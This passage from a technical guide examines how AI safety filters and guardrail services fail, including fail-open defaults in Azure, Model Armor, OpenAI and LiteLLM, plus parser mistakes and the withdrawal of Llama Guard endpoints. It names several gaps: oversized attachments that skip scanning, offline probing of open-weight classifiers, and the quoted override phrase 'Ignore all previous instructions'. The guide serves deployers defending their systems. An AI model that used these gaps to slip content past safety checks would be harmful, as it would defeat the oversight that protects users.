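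| Rule | Score 0, not evaluated | Score 15, likely a bot | Score 80, likely a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block below 30 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Block 1, challenge 2 to 29 | Allow | Challenge | Allow |

If every request scores 0, the first rule blocks the site's human visitors, so that site fails closed. The second rule lets in all bots, so that site fails open. The owners may not have thought of these rules as decisions about outages.

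Error handling can't catch this, because a score of 0 arrives in the usual field of a successful response.

The same fault would usually be harder to notice in a guardrail service. A low score from Cloudflare indicates a bot, but a low score from a guardrail indicates harmless text, so if every text scored 0, the application would allow everything. Users whose harmful messages get through have no reason to complain, whereas visitors who can't open a website do so within minutes.

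The exposure formula still applies, with *u* covering requests that received a meaningless score as well as those that received none. But *u* is difficult to measure, and a deployer who counts only errors would record it as zero.

A deployer can partly fix this by testing for the special value before comparing anything and treating it as a missing answer. This works only when the vendor documents such a value and the fault produces it. IsDown's *Bot Management Issues* (2025), another copy of a vendor's notice, reports that on 3 December 2025 Cloudflare's customers saw more blocked traffic because of an incorrect bot score of 1. That is a valid score, meaning Cloudflare is nearly certain the request is automated, so no check on a single response could have shown that it was wrong. A deployer would have had to notice that far more requests than usual were scoring 1.

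### Errors in minutes, wrong answers in weeks

Cloudflare had a fix for that fault in place within minutes of its first notice, but other wrong results lasted longer. On 5 May 2026, it began investigating two bot-detection rules that were matching traffic they shouldn't. It first dated the problem to 1 April, then found an earlier start for some customers, according to Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026). The rules had been wrong for at least 34 days before the public investigation began. The November crash, by comparison, had set off an automated alarm in three minutes. Cloudflare turned the rules off, monitored the service over a weekend and closed the incident on 18 May.

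This compares one crash with one scoring fault, and the two differed greatly in size. The November outage stopped much of Cloudflare's traffic, while the faulty rules affected only some customers. Still, the difference in detection time is to be expected, since a crash shows up in error counts but a wrong match does not.

Fixing false positives can cause a classifier to miss more bots. In February 2026, Cloudflare turned off a set of detections that had been flagging legitimate visitors. It warned that customers might then see less of their traffic detected as automated (IsDown, *Bot Management Issues*, 2026).

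Even the notices can be hard to interpret. Pingoru's *Bot Management* (2026) records that on 3 June 2026 Cloudflare reported that some legitimate requests were getting "a high bot score" and that customers' rules might block them. On Cloudflare's scale, a high score indicates a person. Cloudflare presumably meant low scores, so a customer who checked the logs for unusually high ones would have been looking for the wrong thing.

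### Fail stale

A routine automatic update meant to keep the classifier current caused the November outage. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, Cloudflare acknowledged that it released new software in stages but sent changes like this one to its whole network within seconds. Fast updates help the classifier keep up with bot operators, who change their methods to evade it, but they also allowed a bad file to reach the whole network before anyone could stop it.

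By spring 2026, Cloudflare had begun releasing most such changes gradually and reversing them automatically if traffic suffered. It also decided that a component that can't read new data should "fail stale", meaning that it keeps using the last version that worked. If no old version is available, the component fails open when reduced protection is better than no service, and closed otherwise. Cloudflare chose to have the bot classifier fail open.

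Failing stale, or falling back on an earlier copy, is an attractive option for a classifier because a model a few hours out of date will give nearly the same answers as a current one. But only the vendor can do this, since a deployer who rents a classifier has no earlier copy, apart from stored results for texts it has already checked.

Failing open still requires Cloudflare to give the customer's rules a score. If it used 0, the rule that blocks everything below 30 would still block human visitors, even though the proxy had failed open. Its December plan describes letting traffic through with "a passable classification", which suggests a score high enough to satisfy most rules. That would keep websites running, but unless Cloudflare also marks the score as a default, customers could not tell whether a request had been scored as human or not scored at all.

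## What happens to a request when the filter fails: Azure, Google, OpenAI and gateway software

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each document cases in which a safety check fails and the language model's reply reaches the application anyway. On Azure OpenAI and OpenAI's own platform, the response indicates the failure. With Model Armor, Google's screening service, the deployer has to check a separate log. Many deployers also use a gateway, software that passes requests between an application and its vendors and has its own default for what happens when a check fails. LiteLLM, for instance, blocks a request when Model Armor fails, while Google's platform lets the same request through.

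### Azure OpenAI: a missed check with a normal status

Azure's filter fails open when it is down or too slow. According to Microsoft, the request then finishes unfiltered and returns status 200, just as a filtered request would. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the same behaviour in 2024. The current documentation gives no time limit for the filter, so a deployer can't estimate how many replies go unchecked on an ordinary day. Microsoft's newer overview of guardrails in Foundry, the platform that now includes Azure OpenAI, doesn't describe this behaviour.

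When the filter fails, Azure puts an error object where the filter's ratings would normally be, with the code content_filter_error and the message "The contents are not filtered". In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, one customer, henry_coding101 (2025), posted a response in which the documented field, content_filter_results, was empty and the error was in content_filter_result, without the final "s".

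| Part of the response | Filter ran, found nothing | Filter failed, per current documentation | Filter failed, customer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | 200 | 200 | Presumably 200 |
| Text of the reply | Present | Present | Present |
| finish_reason (why the model stopped) | "stop" or "length" | "length" in Microsoft's example | "stop" |
| content_filter_results | A rating for each category | The error | Empty |
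| content_filter_result | Absent | Absent | The error |

Most applications read only the text of the reply, and the code that does this works the same way in all three cases. Microsoft's sample code for .NET, its programming platform, has this gap. It prints the reply and catches exceptions but doesn't check whether the filter ran. Azure returns status 400 when it blocks a prompt, which causes an exception. A missed check doesn't cause one, so the sample prints the unfiltered reply as usual.

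Microsoft recommends checking that content_filter_results contains no error. A program that checked only this would have passed the customer's reply, because the field was empty. The 2024 documentation called the field content_filter_result, without the final "s". Code written from that documentation would have caught this failure but could miss an error reported under the current name.

The customer was testing a blocklist with a Cantonese term for self-harm that Azure's classifiers had not recognised. Azure blocked the term in a prompt but let through a reply that contained it. The same response rated the prompt safe in every category, so only the check on the reply had failed. According to the thread's title, this always happened, which suggests a lasting fault in that setup rather than a brief outage. Nobody in the thread found the cause.

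A safer program looks for evidence that the filter ran. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* explains that, with annotations on, Azure returns a severity rating for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The program can treat any prompt or reply missing one or more of these ratings as unchecked, whichever field the error is in. An empty field can also mean that annotations are off, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, but then the program would reject every reply and the developer would find the mistake in the first test.

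### Model Armor: a normal answer proves little

Model Armor screens prompts and replies for harmful content, jailbreaks and sensitive data. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) can call it automatically. A deployer either names a saved set of filter settings (a "template") in each request or sets minimum filter settings ("floor settings") for the whole project.

According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request when Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google Cloud warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or replies.

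Configuration mistakes have the opposite effect. If the platform sends a request to a region that has Model Armor but not the deployer's template, the request fails with a "Template not found" error, whereas a request sent to a region without Model Armor goes through unscreened. Treating the two cases differently makes some sense, because a deployer can correct a missing template but can't repair Google's servers. In blocking mode, the platform also reports permission and quota problems.

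When Model Armor blocks a prompt, the response gives MODEL_ARMOR as the blockReason. A normal answer without that reason has at least four possible explanations:

- Model Armor screened the text and found nothing.
- Model Armor found a violation but was in inspect-only mode, which is the default when a deployer adds the platform to the floor settings with Google's command-line tool.
- The platform skipped the screening.
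- The violation was in an attached document, such as a PDF, which this integration doesn't screen.

Google Cloud suggests testing the setup with a prompt that breaks the deployer's rules. If the prompt is blocked, screening worked for that request. A deployer could repeat the test every five minutes to detect a long outage, but would still miss an error that affected only a few customers' requests between tests.

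Once the deployer turns it on, Cloud Logging, Google's log service, records the results of screening, including violations in inspect-only mode. The deployer can compare the log with the application's own count of requests. If the application sent 10,000 prompts and the log has results for 9,940, the other 60 probably went unscreened. The deployer can find and review the replies to those prompts, but only after they have gone out.

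The choice between a template and floor settings also affects what protection remains if Model Armor fails. When a request specifies a template, the platform ignores its own adjustable safety filters, and a deployer who sets both a template and those filters in one request gets an error. Floor settings can run alongside the filters, and the stricter result applies. A deployer who uses floor settings with the platform's filters therefore still has those filters if Model Armor fails. A deployer who uses a template probably has only the model's own refusals and Google's fixed protections against the most severe harms.

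### OpenAI: an error where the scores should be

When OpenAI returns moderation scores with a reply, the result for either the prompt or the reply can be an error instead of scores. OpenAI still sends the reply, so the deployer's code has to keep unchecked replies from reaching the user.

OpenAI's guide recommends checking each result's type before reading any scores. This short function follows the same order and returns True only if both checks ran and neither flagged anything:

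```python
def may_show(response):
    checks = response.moderation
    if checks is None:
        return False
    for result in (checks.input, checks.output):
        if result.type == "error":
            return False
        if result.flagged:
            return False
    return True
```

A deployer with its own thresholds would compare scores instead of checking the flag. The check for an error still has to come first, because an error response has no flag and some code defaults to False when a value is missing.

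OpenAI's code examples handle moderation failures differently depending on the programming language. The JavaScript and Java versions stop if the moderation results are missing or contain an error. The Python version checks only for errors, though it would crash if the results were missing. The Ruby version prints the response without checking it, so Ruby developers must add their own check.

The function above is for OpenAI's Responses interface. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface puts the results in lists, and a request for several alternative replies produces one result for each. Code that reads only the first result would leave the other replies unchecked, even though the service had scored them.

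If only the check on the reply failed, the application can send the stored reply to the separate moderation endpoint, which is free, instead of generating it again. This helps with a brief fault but probably not with a longer one, because the endpoint uses the same classifier.

### What gateways and libraries do by default

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that can call guardrail services from many companies. Its general guardrail settings block requests by default when a check fails. Acteon, another gateway, also blocks them by default.

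OpenAI's Guardrails library, which developers install inside an application, lets a request continue by default when a check fails to run. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the failed check returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as for harmless text. A library from Mend, a software-security company, has the same default but also marks the result `execution_failed=True`, so a developer who checks that field can tell a failed check from harmless text.

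Some products have separate settings for different kinds of filter failure. Fiddler, which sells monitoring and guardrails for AI systems, has one setting in its LiteLLM integration for an unreachable endpoint and another for a check that fails inside Fiddler's own service.

| Software and type of failure | Default | Setting that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, guardrail unreachable | Block | unreachable_fallback: fail_open |
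| LiteLLM, any guardrail error | Block | fail_on_error: false |
| Acteon, error in the guardrail | Block | fail_open = true |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library, check fails to run | Continue | raise_guardrail_errors=True |
| Mend's library, check fails to run | Continue | raise_guardrail_errors=True |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM, endpoint unreachable | Block | unreachable_fallback: fail_open |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM, internal error or timeout | Continue | failure_mode: closed |

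The last two rows show how a deployer's system can fail open unintentionally. Suppose Fiddler's server responds normally but its classifier times out. LiteLLM has reached the endpoint, so its own setting doesn't block the request, and Fiddler's default lets it through. A deployer who had read only LiteLLM's documentation would expect the request to be blocked.

What happens to a request when a classifier fails also depends on which software calls the classifier. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* lists `fail_on_error` as true by default, so an error in Model Armor blocks the request. When Google's own platform calls Model Armor, the same error lets the request through. A deployer who switches from one route to the other therefore changes how errors are handled, even if the classifier, template and threshold stay the same.

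By default, LiteLLM also blocks documents that it can't submit to Model Armor, such as files over 4 MB and files that the request only links to. If a deployer turns fail_on_error off to keep requests going through during an outage, these documents go through unscanned even when Model Armor is working. Any user can then bypass the document check by attaching a file over 4 MB. A narrower setting, skip_unscannable_attachments, lets through only the linked files and still blocks requests when Model Armor returns an error.

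LiteLLM's name for this setting varies by guardrail. It is `unreachable_fallback` in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* and `block_on_error` for a service called PromptGuard. A proposed code change, LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS guardrail enhancements*, calls it `fallback_on_error` for a product from the security company Palo Alto Networks. All three block by default. A deployer who copies a setting from one guardrail to another should test it, because software sometimes accepts a setting it doesn't use. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept `fail_on_error` but ignore it.

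OpenAI calls its library's default mode "fail-safe", meaning that the request continues if the filter fails. The mode that stops the request is called "fail-secure". These names can mislead too, because "fail-safe" in engineering usually means that a broken machine moves to a safe state, as when a train's brakes engage after losing air pressure.

A developer can see these defaults only by making a check fail, for example by giving the guardrail a wrong address in a test copy of the application. Testing with a forbidden prompt only shows how the guardrail handles a violation when the check works. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that the library stops the request by default when it detects a violation. A similar library from the company Guardrails AI logs the violation and continues by default.

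### Why a deployer might fail open

On 12 June 2025, a failure in Service Control took down much of Google Cloud. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's interfaces is authorised and within its quota. In May, engineers had added a new kind of quota check without adequate error handling. In June, someone added a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) includes the full text of Google's incident report.

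Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and turned off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. The largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded the database they depended on. Ventrata, a booking-software company, had trouble with its customers' online orders and payments. Those orders failed because the program that checks requests had crashed, even though they weren't suspicious and most were presumably well within any quota.

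Google planned to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests could continue if one check broke. Failing open makes sense when a missed check does little damage, such as when a customer exceeds a quota for 40 minutes and Google loses some computing capacity. It is harder to justify for a safety filter, because an unchecked message to a vulnerable teenager can do irreversible harm. Google presumably doesn't intend to let unauthorised requests through either, although its report doesn't distinguish quota checks from authorisation checks.

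In a closer parallel, a safety filter failed on 27 February 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change reduced the capacity of the filtering service behind all Gemini models on Vertex AI. For one hour and 58 minutes, customers using Google's global endpoint or its US regions got more errors than usual, although the models were apparently fine. It's unclear whether Google had designed the filter to fail closed or whether requests piled up behind it, but customers lost replies.

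Pay-as-you-go customers mostly got a misleading error, status 429 "Resource Exhausted", which they could easily take to mean they had used too much. Google Cloud's first notice, *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), mentioned a configuration change but not the safety filter. If Gemini's filter had failed open as Azure's does, customers would probably have kept getting replies, but without filtering.

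Latency is the other argument for failing open. Suppose 99% of checks finish within one second and 99.9% within three. A deployer that fails closed after one second refuses 1% of requests even when there is no outage. Waiting three seconds cuts that to 0.1%, but some customers then wait up to three seconds for the check alone. A deployer that fails open after one second refuses no requests because of slow checks, and no customer waits more than a second for the check.

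The drawback is that 1% of requests always go unchecked. Over a 30-day month, that equals about seven hours of complete outage, longer than most of the moderation outages OpenAI has reported. Long messages probably take longest to check, so the unchecked 1% may include more than its share of complicated prompts. A deployer whose filter fails open therefore needs to count timeouts as well as outages.

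### Why a deployer might fail closed

Acteon's explanation is that operators turned the guardrail on because they wanted a safety check, so they would expect the action to stop if the check can't run. This reasoning is less convincing for Azure's filter, which is on by default for every customer, including some who might prefer an unfiltered reply to none. As with Acteon, deployers choose to add Model Armor and OpenAI's Guardrails library, but both fail open.

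Failing open is dangerous mainly because unchecked replies may reach users when nobody is watching. During Google's June 2025 outage, some customers lost their monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud. Google's public status service went down too, and the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. A deployer that fails open and relies on alerts from the same cloud could lose the guardrail and the alerts at the same time.

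Some faults also last until someone fixes them. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of an error that doesn't stop its library. If a guardrail uses a model that the vendor later withdraws, every check from then on will fail, and the application will keep answering. If it failed closed instead, customers would complain the same day and someone would correct the name.

Counting failed checks can create much of the same pressure without refusing customers. Acteon increases its error counter whether it blocks or allows the request. The change proposed for LiteLLM's Palo Alto Networks guardrail adds an "unscanned" marker to responses that skipped the check. An alert based on such a count should run on servers that don't depend on the guardrail vendor, and someone has to be available to receive it at night. A small company without overnight on-call staff has a stronger reason to fail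 closed at night, even if it fails open during the day.

### A second classifier

A deployer can send requests to another classifier when the first one fails. The standby can be less accurate and still be useful. One that misses 30% of harmful messages still stops 70% of them during an outage, while failing open stops none. It will also let through most of the legitimate requests that failing closed would refuse.

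The second service has to be a standby, though, not another mandatory check. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes both arrangements. In a simple policy, every guardrail runs and any failure blocks the request. In a pipeline, the guardrails run in order, and the deployer chooses what happens after each result. Suppose each of two services is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other. If the application needs both, at least one is down for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with a single service. If it needs only one, it is without a classifier for about half a minute a year, when both are down.

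A standby filter needs its own thresholds, and the deployer has to maintain its account, permissions and quota even though it may run for only a few hours a year. If the standby normally receives ten requests a day and suddenly gets the application's full traffic, its vendor may reject most requests for exceeding a rate limit. Regular tests at full volume would reveal this, but they cost money. Using a standby from another company also means sending users' messages to one more organisation, which some deployers' privacy terms prohibit.

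A deployer that runs a small classifier on its own servers avoids the extra vendor and its rate limits, but has to pay for hardware that sits mostly idle and update the model itself.

### A restricted mode

An application can keep its safer functions running while the guardrail is down. The garden shop's assistant could stop answering free-text questions and instead offer buttons for opening hours, deliveries and returns, with answers an employee wrote in advance. Customers could still track an order, but anyone with a question about wasps would have to wait or call the shop.

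A deployer can also fail open only for certain types of request. It might let plain conversation continue but turn off image generation and any tools that send emails or spend money, because mistakes there are harder to undo. A deployer could also handle errors differently for prompts and replies, which the gateway company WSO2 lets customers configure separately. If the check on a prompt returns an error, the deployer could let the prompt through but still require the reply to pass its own check before users see it. This works for an isolated error, but if the whole service is down, no reply will pass.

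Most of the work in adding a restricted mode is design and testing. Someone has to decide in advance which functions are safe without a filter, build a second version of the application and make sure that it starts when it should. If the trigger is too sensitive, a few slow checks will put every customer into restricted mode, so the deployer might require, say, 20 failures in a minute before switching. The deployer still has to choose between failing open and failing closed for requests whose checks fail before the switch.

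The simplest variation is for the application to fail open for the first ten minutes of an outage, then fail closed or enter restricted mode. This hides short outages from customers and limits how long messages go unchecked during a long one. Someone who has been waiting for the filter to fail can still get many harmful messages through in those ten minutes.

### Queueing

An application can hold messages until the classifier works again. Every message still gets checked and none is refused because of the outage, but users have to wait. This suits product reviews, forum posts and marketing emails much better than conversation.

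The delay lasts longer than the outage, because new messages keep arriving while the classifier works through the old ones. If λ messages arrive each minute, the outage lasts *T* minutes and the classifier can then check μ messages a minute, the backlog takes

λ*T* ÷ (μ − λ)

minutes to clear. With 100 messages a minute and a limit of 500 checks a minute, a 49-minute outage leaves 4,900 messages, which take about 12 minutes to clear. After an outage of 36 hours, like OpenAI's in November 2025, the backlog would be 216,000 messages and take nine hours. If the deployer normally uses 450 of its 500 checks a minute, even the 49-minute outage takes more than seven hours to clear.

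A queue also needs storage, a maximum length and a rule for messages that are too old to matter. A forum may want to publish posts a day late, but a day-old answer to "Is the shop open now?" is no longer useful. Retrying the whole queue as soon as the vendor recovers could overload the classifier again, much as the restarting programs did in Google's June outage. Deployers can avoid this by releasing messages gradually and adding random delays between retries.

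### Checking afterwards

The last option is to show the text first and check it later. LiteLLM's logging_only mode does this. It sends recorded prompts and completed replies to Model Armor without delaying or blocking anything, and records whether each check succeeded, flagged the text or got no response. LiteLLM intends the mode for testing a Model Armor template before enforcing it. A deployer whose system fails open can do something similar after an outage by running the filter on stored messages that went unchecked.

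In Azure's default streaming mode, the filter approves each block of text before the user sees it. The Asynchronous Filter option is faster because Azure sends the text immediately and runs the filter alongside. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops. Microsoft guarantees that the violation signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 170 words of English and enough for a short set of instructions. The deployer's application then has to remove what the user has already seen.

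Microsoft illustrates the asynchronous mode with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The first words reach the user before the filter detects protected text and stops the reply. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. Customers who choose the asynchronous mode may also lose some legal protection, because Microsoft's commitment on copyright claims might not cover material that the filter flags late.

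How well a late check works depends on what the deployer can still do about the text. A forum can delete a post that ten people have seen before a thousand more see it. A chat service can't take back a reply the user has already read, but it can suspend the account of someone seeking dangerous instructions or have a trained person contact someone who may be at risk. In both cases the deployer has to store messages long enough to check them, which creates a privacy risk, and employ people to act on the results, because the check alone only shows how many harmful messages got through.

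## Llama Guard on hosting platforms: endpoints withdrawn while the weights remain available

Unlike an outage, the withdrawal of a hosted classifier is permanent. After OpenAI shut down text-moderation in October 2025, deployers couldn't run it elsewhere because OpenAI had never released its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama Guard series of safety classifiers, so anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download and run these open-weight models.

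Many deployers pay a hosting company to run Llama Guard and call the model over the network. If the host withdraws its endpoint, deployers can run the same weights on another host or on their own server. The two copies may still classify a few borderline texts differently, because some hosts store the weights at lower precision to make the model faster.

Published weights don't prevent silent updates when the host chooses which weights to run. Cloudflare's Guardrails feature was using Llama Guard 3 8B in August 2026, but Cloudflare warns in its *Usage considerations* that the underlying model may change. IBM periodically modifies its own models on watsonx.ai. According to IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle*, applications pick up these modifications automatically, including any change in output.

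### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The dates below come from Groq's *Model Deprecation*, Together AI's *Deprecations* and similar lists kept by SambaNova and IBM. All four companies host open-weight models. Granite Guardian is IBM's own open-weight safety classifier.

| Withdrawn | Host | Model | Notice | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2025 | Together AI | Llama Guard 7B | Not listed | None listed |
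| 6 June 2025 | Groq | Llama Guard 3 8B | 28 days | Llama Guard 4 12B |
| 25 June 2025 | SambaNova | Llama Guard 3 8B | 14 days | "N/A" |
| 8 October 2025 | IBM | Granite Guardian 3 2B | 91 days | Granite Guardian 3 8B |
| 12 November 2025 | IBM, Sydney and Mumbai | Granite Guardian 3 8B | 91 days | None listed |
| 23 December 2025 | Together AI | Llama Guard 3 8B | Not listed | None listed |
| 25 February 2026 | Together AI | Llama Guard 2 8B, Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | Not listed | None listed |
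| 5 March 2026 | Groq | Llama Guard 4 12B | 23 days | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
| 25 August 2026 | Together AI | Llama Guard 4 12B | Not listed | None listed |

Together AI's policy is to give two or three weeks' notice and email affected users, but its changelog has no warning about Llama Guard 4 in the five weeks before the removal. The company did announce a batch of September removals two weeks ahead.

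Moving to another host may only postpone the loss of an endpoint. A deployer who kept Llama Guard 4 by switching from Groq to Together AI in March 2026 would have lost it again in less than six months. IBM's customers in Sydney and Mumbai had a similar problem without changing hosts. IBM recommended Granite Guardian 3 8B as a replacement for the smaller model, then deprecated it there five weeks later.

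### From Llama Guard 4 to gpt-oss-safeguard

On 10 February 2026, Groq emailed customers that it was deprecating Llama Guard 4 in favour of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI. Groq sometimes redirects an old model name to its replacement for a few weeks, but it lists no redirect for Llama Guard 4. Deployers had to change the model name in their own code before 5 March.

They also had to change much more than the model name, because the two models work differently. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen fixed categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice (such as medical advice), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. OpenAI's model has no fixed list and instead judges each text against a policy that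 the deployer has written.

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text and images | Text only |
| Categories | Fourteen, built in | Whatever the deployer's policy defines |
| Output | "safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Whatever format the policy requests |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the new models as text-only, so a deployer who switches to them loses image checks and needs another classifier if users upload photos.

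All fourteen text checks now need a written policy. The example policy in Groq's *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* covers only prompt injection, which is an attempt to override an application's instructions. A deployer who copied it unchanged would block "Ignore all previous instructions" but would have no rule about weapons or suicide. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes some ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, but OpenAI published them only on 24 March, nearly three weeks after Groq's shutdown.

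Putting all the categories into one request is cheap but may reduce accuracy. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models with several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy. By this measure, the 20b model was right 43.6% of the time and the 120b model 46.3%, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Sending a separate request for each category avoids this problem but takes fourteen requests per message.

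Mozilla.ai, which makes a library that runs many guardrail models, has tested both families. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 13% of OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*. OpenAI's model flagged 44%, according to Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI's model did better on WildGuardMix, a mixture of harmful and harmless texts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.92 against Llama Guard's 0.83. These results don't show what Groq's customers should have expected, because Mozilla.ai tested Llama Guard 3, not 4, and doesn't state which policy it gave OpenAI's model. A stricter policy would produce more false positives from the same weights.

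Neither model returns a score through Mozilla.ai's library, so if the new model blocks too much, a deployer can't raise the threshold τ and has to reword the policy instead. The garden shop, for example, could add a sentence allowing questions about killing insects.

### A parser that looks for "unsafe"

An application needs a parser to turn the classifier's text into a decision. Mozilla.ai's parser for Llama Guard rejects a text if the output contains the word "unsafe" and accepts it otherwise. This works for Llama Guard, but Groq's example for the new model returns JSON with "violation" set to 1 or 0 and a short rationale.

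Groq shows the model's output for a message that orders it to drop its restrictions. The output has "violation" set to 1 and a rationale that describes the message as a clear prompt injection attack, but it doesn't contain the word "unsafe", so the old parser would let the message through.

A stricter parser that accepts only the exact word "safe" makes the opposite mistake:

| Output | Block if it contains "unsafe" | Allow only if it is exactly "safe" |
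|---|---|---|
| safe | Allow | Allow |
| unsafe, S9 | Block | Block |
| "violation": 1, "rationale": "Clear prompt injection" | Allow | Block |
| "violation": 0, "rationale": "Normal request" | Allow | Block |
| "violation": 0, "rationale": "Nothing unsafe here" | Block | Block |

With the new model, the first parser in effect fails open and the second fails closed. Both receive a normal response with status 200. If the deployer tests the first parser only with ordinary questions, almost all pass and the migration appears to have worked. Testing it with one message that the policy clearly forbids would probably expose the mistake.

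A safer parser reads the field itself and blocks anything it can't interpret:

```python
import json

def blocked(reply):
    try:
        return json.loads(reply)["violation"] != 0
    except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError):
        return True
```

How well this function works depends on the policy it uses. If a deployer changes only the model name in the old request, the new model receives a user's message with no policy. It might answer the message as an ordinary chatbot would, and the old parser would probably allow the message. This function would block it because the answer wouldn't be valid JSON with a "violation" field.

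### Self-hosting

A deployer can avoid being affected by the next withdrawal by running the weights on a server it owns or rents. At two bytes per parameter, Llama Guard 4's 12 billion parameters take up about 24 GB of memory, so one large graphics processor (GPU) is enough. Even the 120b version of OpenAI's classifier fits on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

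Whether renting a GPU costs more than paying Cloudflare per token depends mostly on traffic. In *llama-guard-3-8b*, Cloudflare lists a price of $0.484 per million input tokens. Suppose each check uses 500 tokens, including the list of categories, and a suitable GPU rents for $2 an hour. The GPU costs $48 a day regardless of traffic, which would pay for about 200,000 checks at Cloudflare's price. A deployer with 10,000 checks a day would pay Cloudflare about $2.40 a day.

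A single GPU also leaves the deployer with no backup if it fails, and adding a second doubles the break-even point to 400,000 checks a day. The deployer needs enough capacity for the busiest hour and its own staff to fix servers that fail at night or on weekends. Self-hosting therefore removes the risk that a host will withdraw the endpoint, but it can easily lead to more outages than a good host would have.

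Software details that a host normally handles can also be an obstacle. Mozilla.ai's library leaves out Llama Guard 4 because the model needs image-processing software that the library doesn't include. OpenAI's classifier works correctly only with "harmony", the conversation format OpenAI used to train it.

Renting a private copy from the old host would be easier, but it isn't always possible. Together AI rents dedicated hardware by the minute for many withdrawn models, but it requires a monthly reservation for the five Llama Guard models it has dropped. SambaNova moved Llama Guard 3 to SambaStack, a separate product, and tells customers who want to keep a withdrawn model to contact its sales team.

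### Whether to fix a version

The main reason to fix a version is to make decisions repeatable. If a user appeals a block from six months ago, the deployer can run the same text through the same weights and see whether the result holds. Thresholds and tests remain valid, and nobody outside the organisation can change what the application blocks. A pinned snapshot of a closed model offers much of this until the vendor shuts it down.

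A fixed classifier keeps its biases and misses new slang, as with Perspective's first version. Attackers can also download open weights and try thousands of phrasings on their own computers until one passes. That phrasing will work on every application that uses the same fixed version. The vendor of a closed service can notice repeated attempts and may be able to block the phrasing with an update.

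OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that gpt-oss-safeguard interprets the developer's policy when it classifies a text. With a conventional classifier, changing the policy means retraining. A deployer of gpt-oss-safeguard can therefore keep the weights unchanged and still add a new drug name or scam to the policy on the day it appears. Every edit can change other decisions, though, so the policy needs a version number and its own tests. Rewording the policy also won't help if the model can't understand a disguised message.

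Pinning a version is probably better for a deployer that will regularly test newer ones. The classifier then goes out of date only between tests, and the deployer decides when it changes. A small organisation that pins a version and forgets about it may be worse off than one that accepts the vendor's updates, because nobody will notice what the old classifier has begun to miss.

### Running two versions side by side

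A deployer can test a new model by sending every text to both the old and new models, acting only on the old one's decisions, and storing the new one's results for comparison. Groq began hosting gpt-oss-safeguard-20b when OpenAI released it in October 2025, four months before Llama Guard 4 shut down. Groq's customers could have used those four months to compare the two models, but those who waited for the deprecation email had 23 days.

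Reviewers only need to label the texts on which the models disagree. On the others, both models are right or both are wrong, so switching changes nothing. Suppose 10,000 messages give these invented results:

| | New model allows | New model blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model allows | 9,600 | 160 |
| Old model blocks | 40 | 200 |

Reviewers label 200 messages instead of 10,000. Of the 160 that only the new model blocks, they find 50 harmful and 110 harmless. Of the 40 that only the old model blocks, 30 are harmful and 10 harmless. Switching would therefore stop 20 more harmful messages (50 − 30) and wrongly block 100 more harmless ones (110 − 10).

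If the two models were equally good at catching harmful messages, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The increase in false positives is far too large to be chance. Reading the 110 harmless messages may also reveal a pattern, such as questions about pest control, that one more sentence in the policy would fix. But the comparison can't reveal harmful messages that both models miss. To estimate how many there are, reviewers also have to label a random sample of the 9,600 messages that both allowed.

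Together AI recommends A/B testing a replacement model, then gradually shifting traffic to it. An A/B test sends each request to only one of the two models, so the deployer never sees how both judge the same text, and some users are exposed to the new model's mistakes. For a classifier, it is more useful to run both models on every message. This roughly doubles the cost of checking, but a few weeks is usually enough. A gradual shift still makes sense afterwards, since it can reveal slow responses or rate limits that a comparison of decisions would miss.

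With open weights, a deployer who missed the deadline can still make the comparison, even months after the host has withdrawn the old model. They can rent a GPU for an afternoon, download the model and run it on stored messages.

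## Experiments that detect unannounced changes

Researchers have for years tracked changes in commercial AI services by sending them a fixed set of inputs, storing the answers and sending the same inputs again later. Most of these experiments covered speech recognisers, sentiment classifiers or language models. Only a few covered safety classifiers, but much of the method also applies to them.

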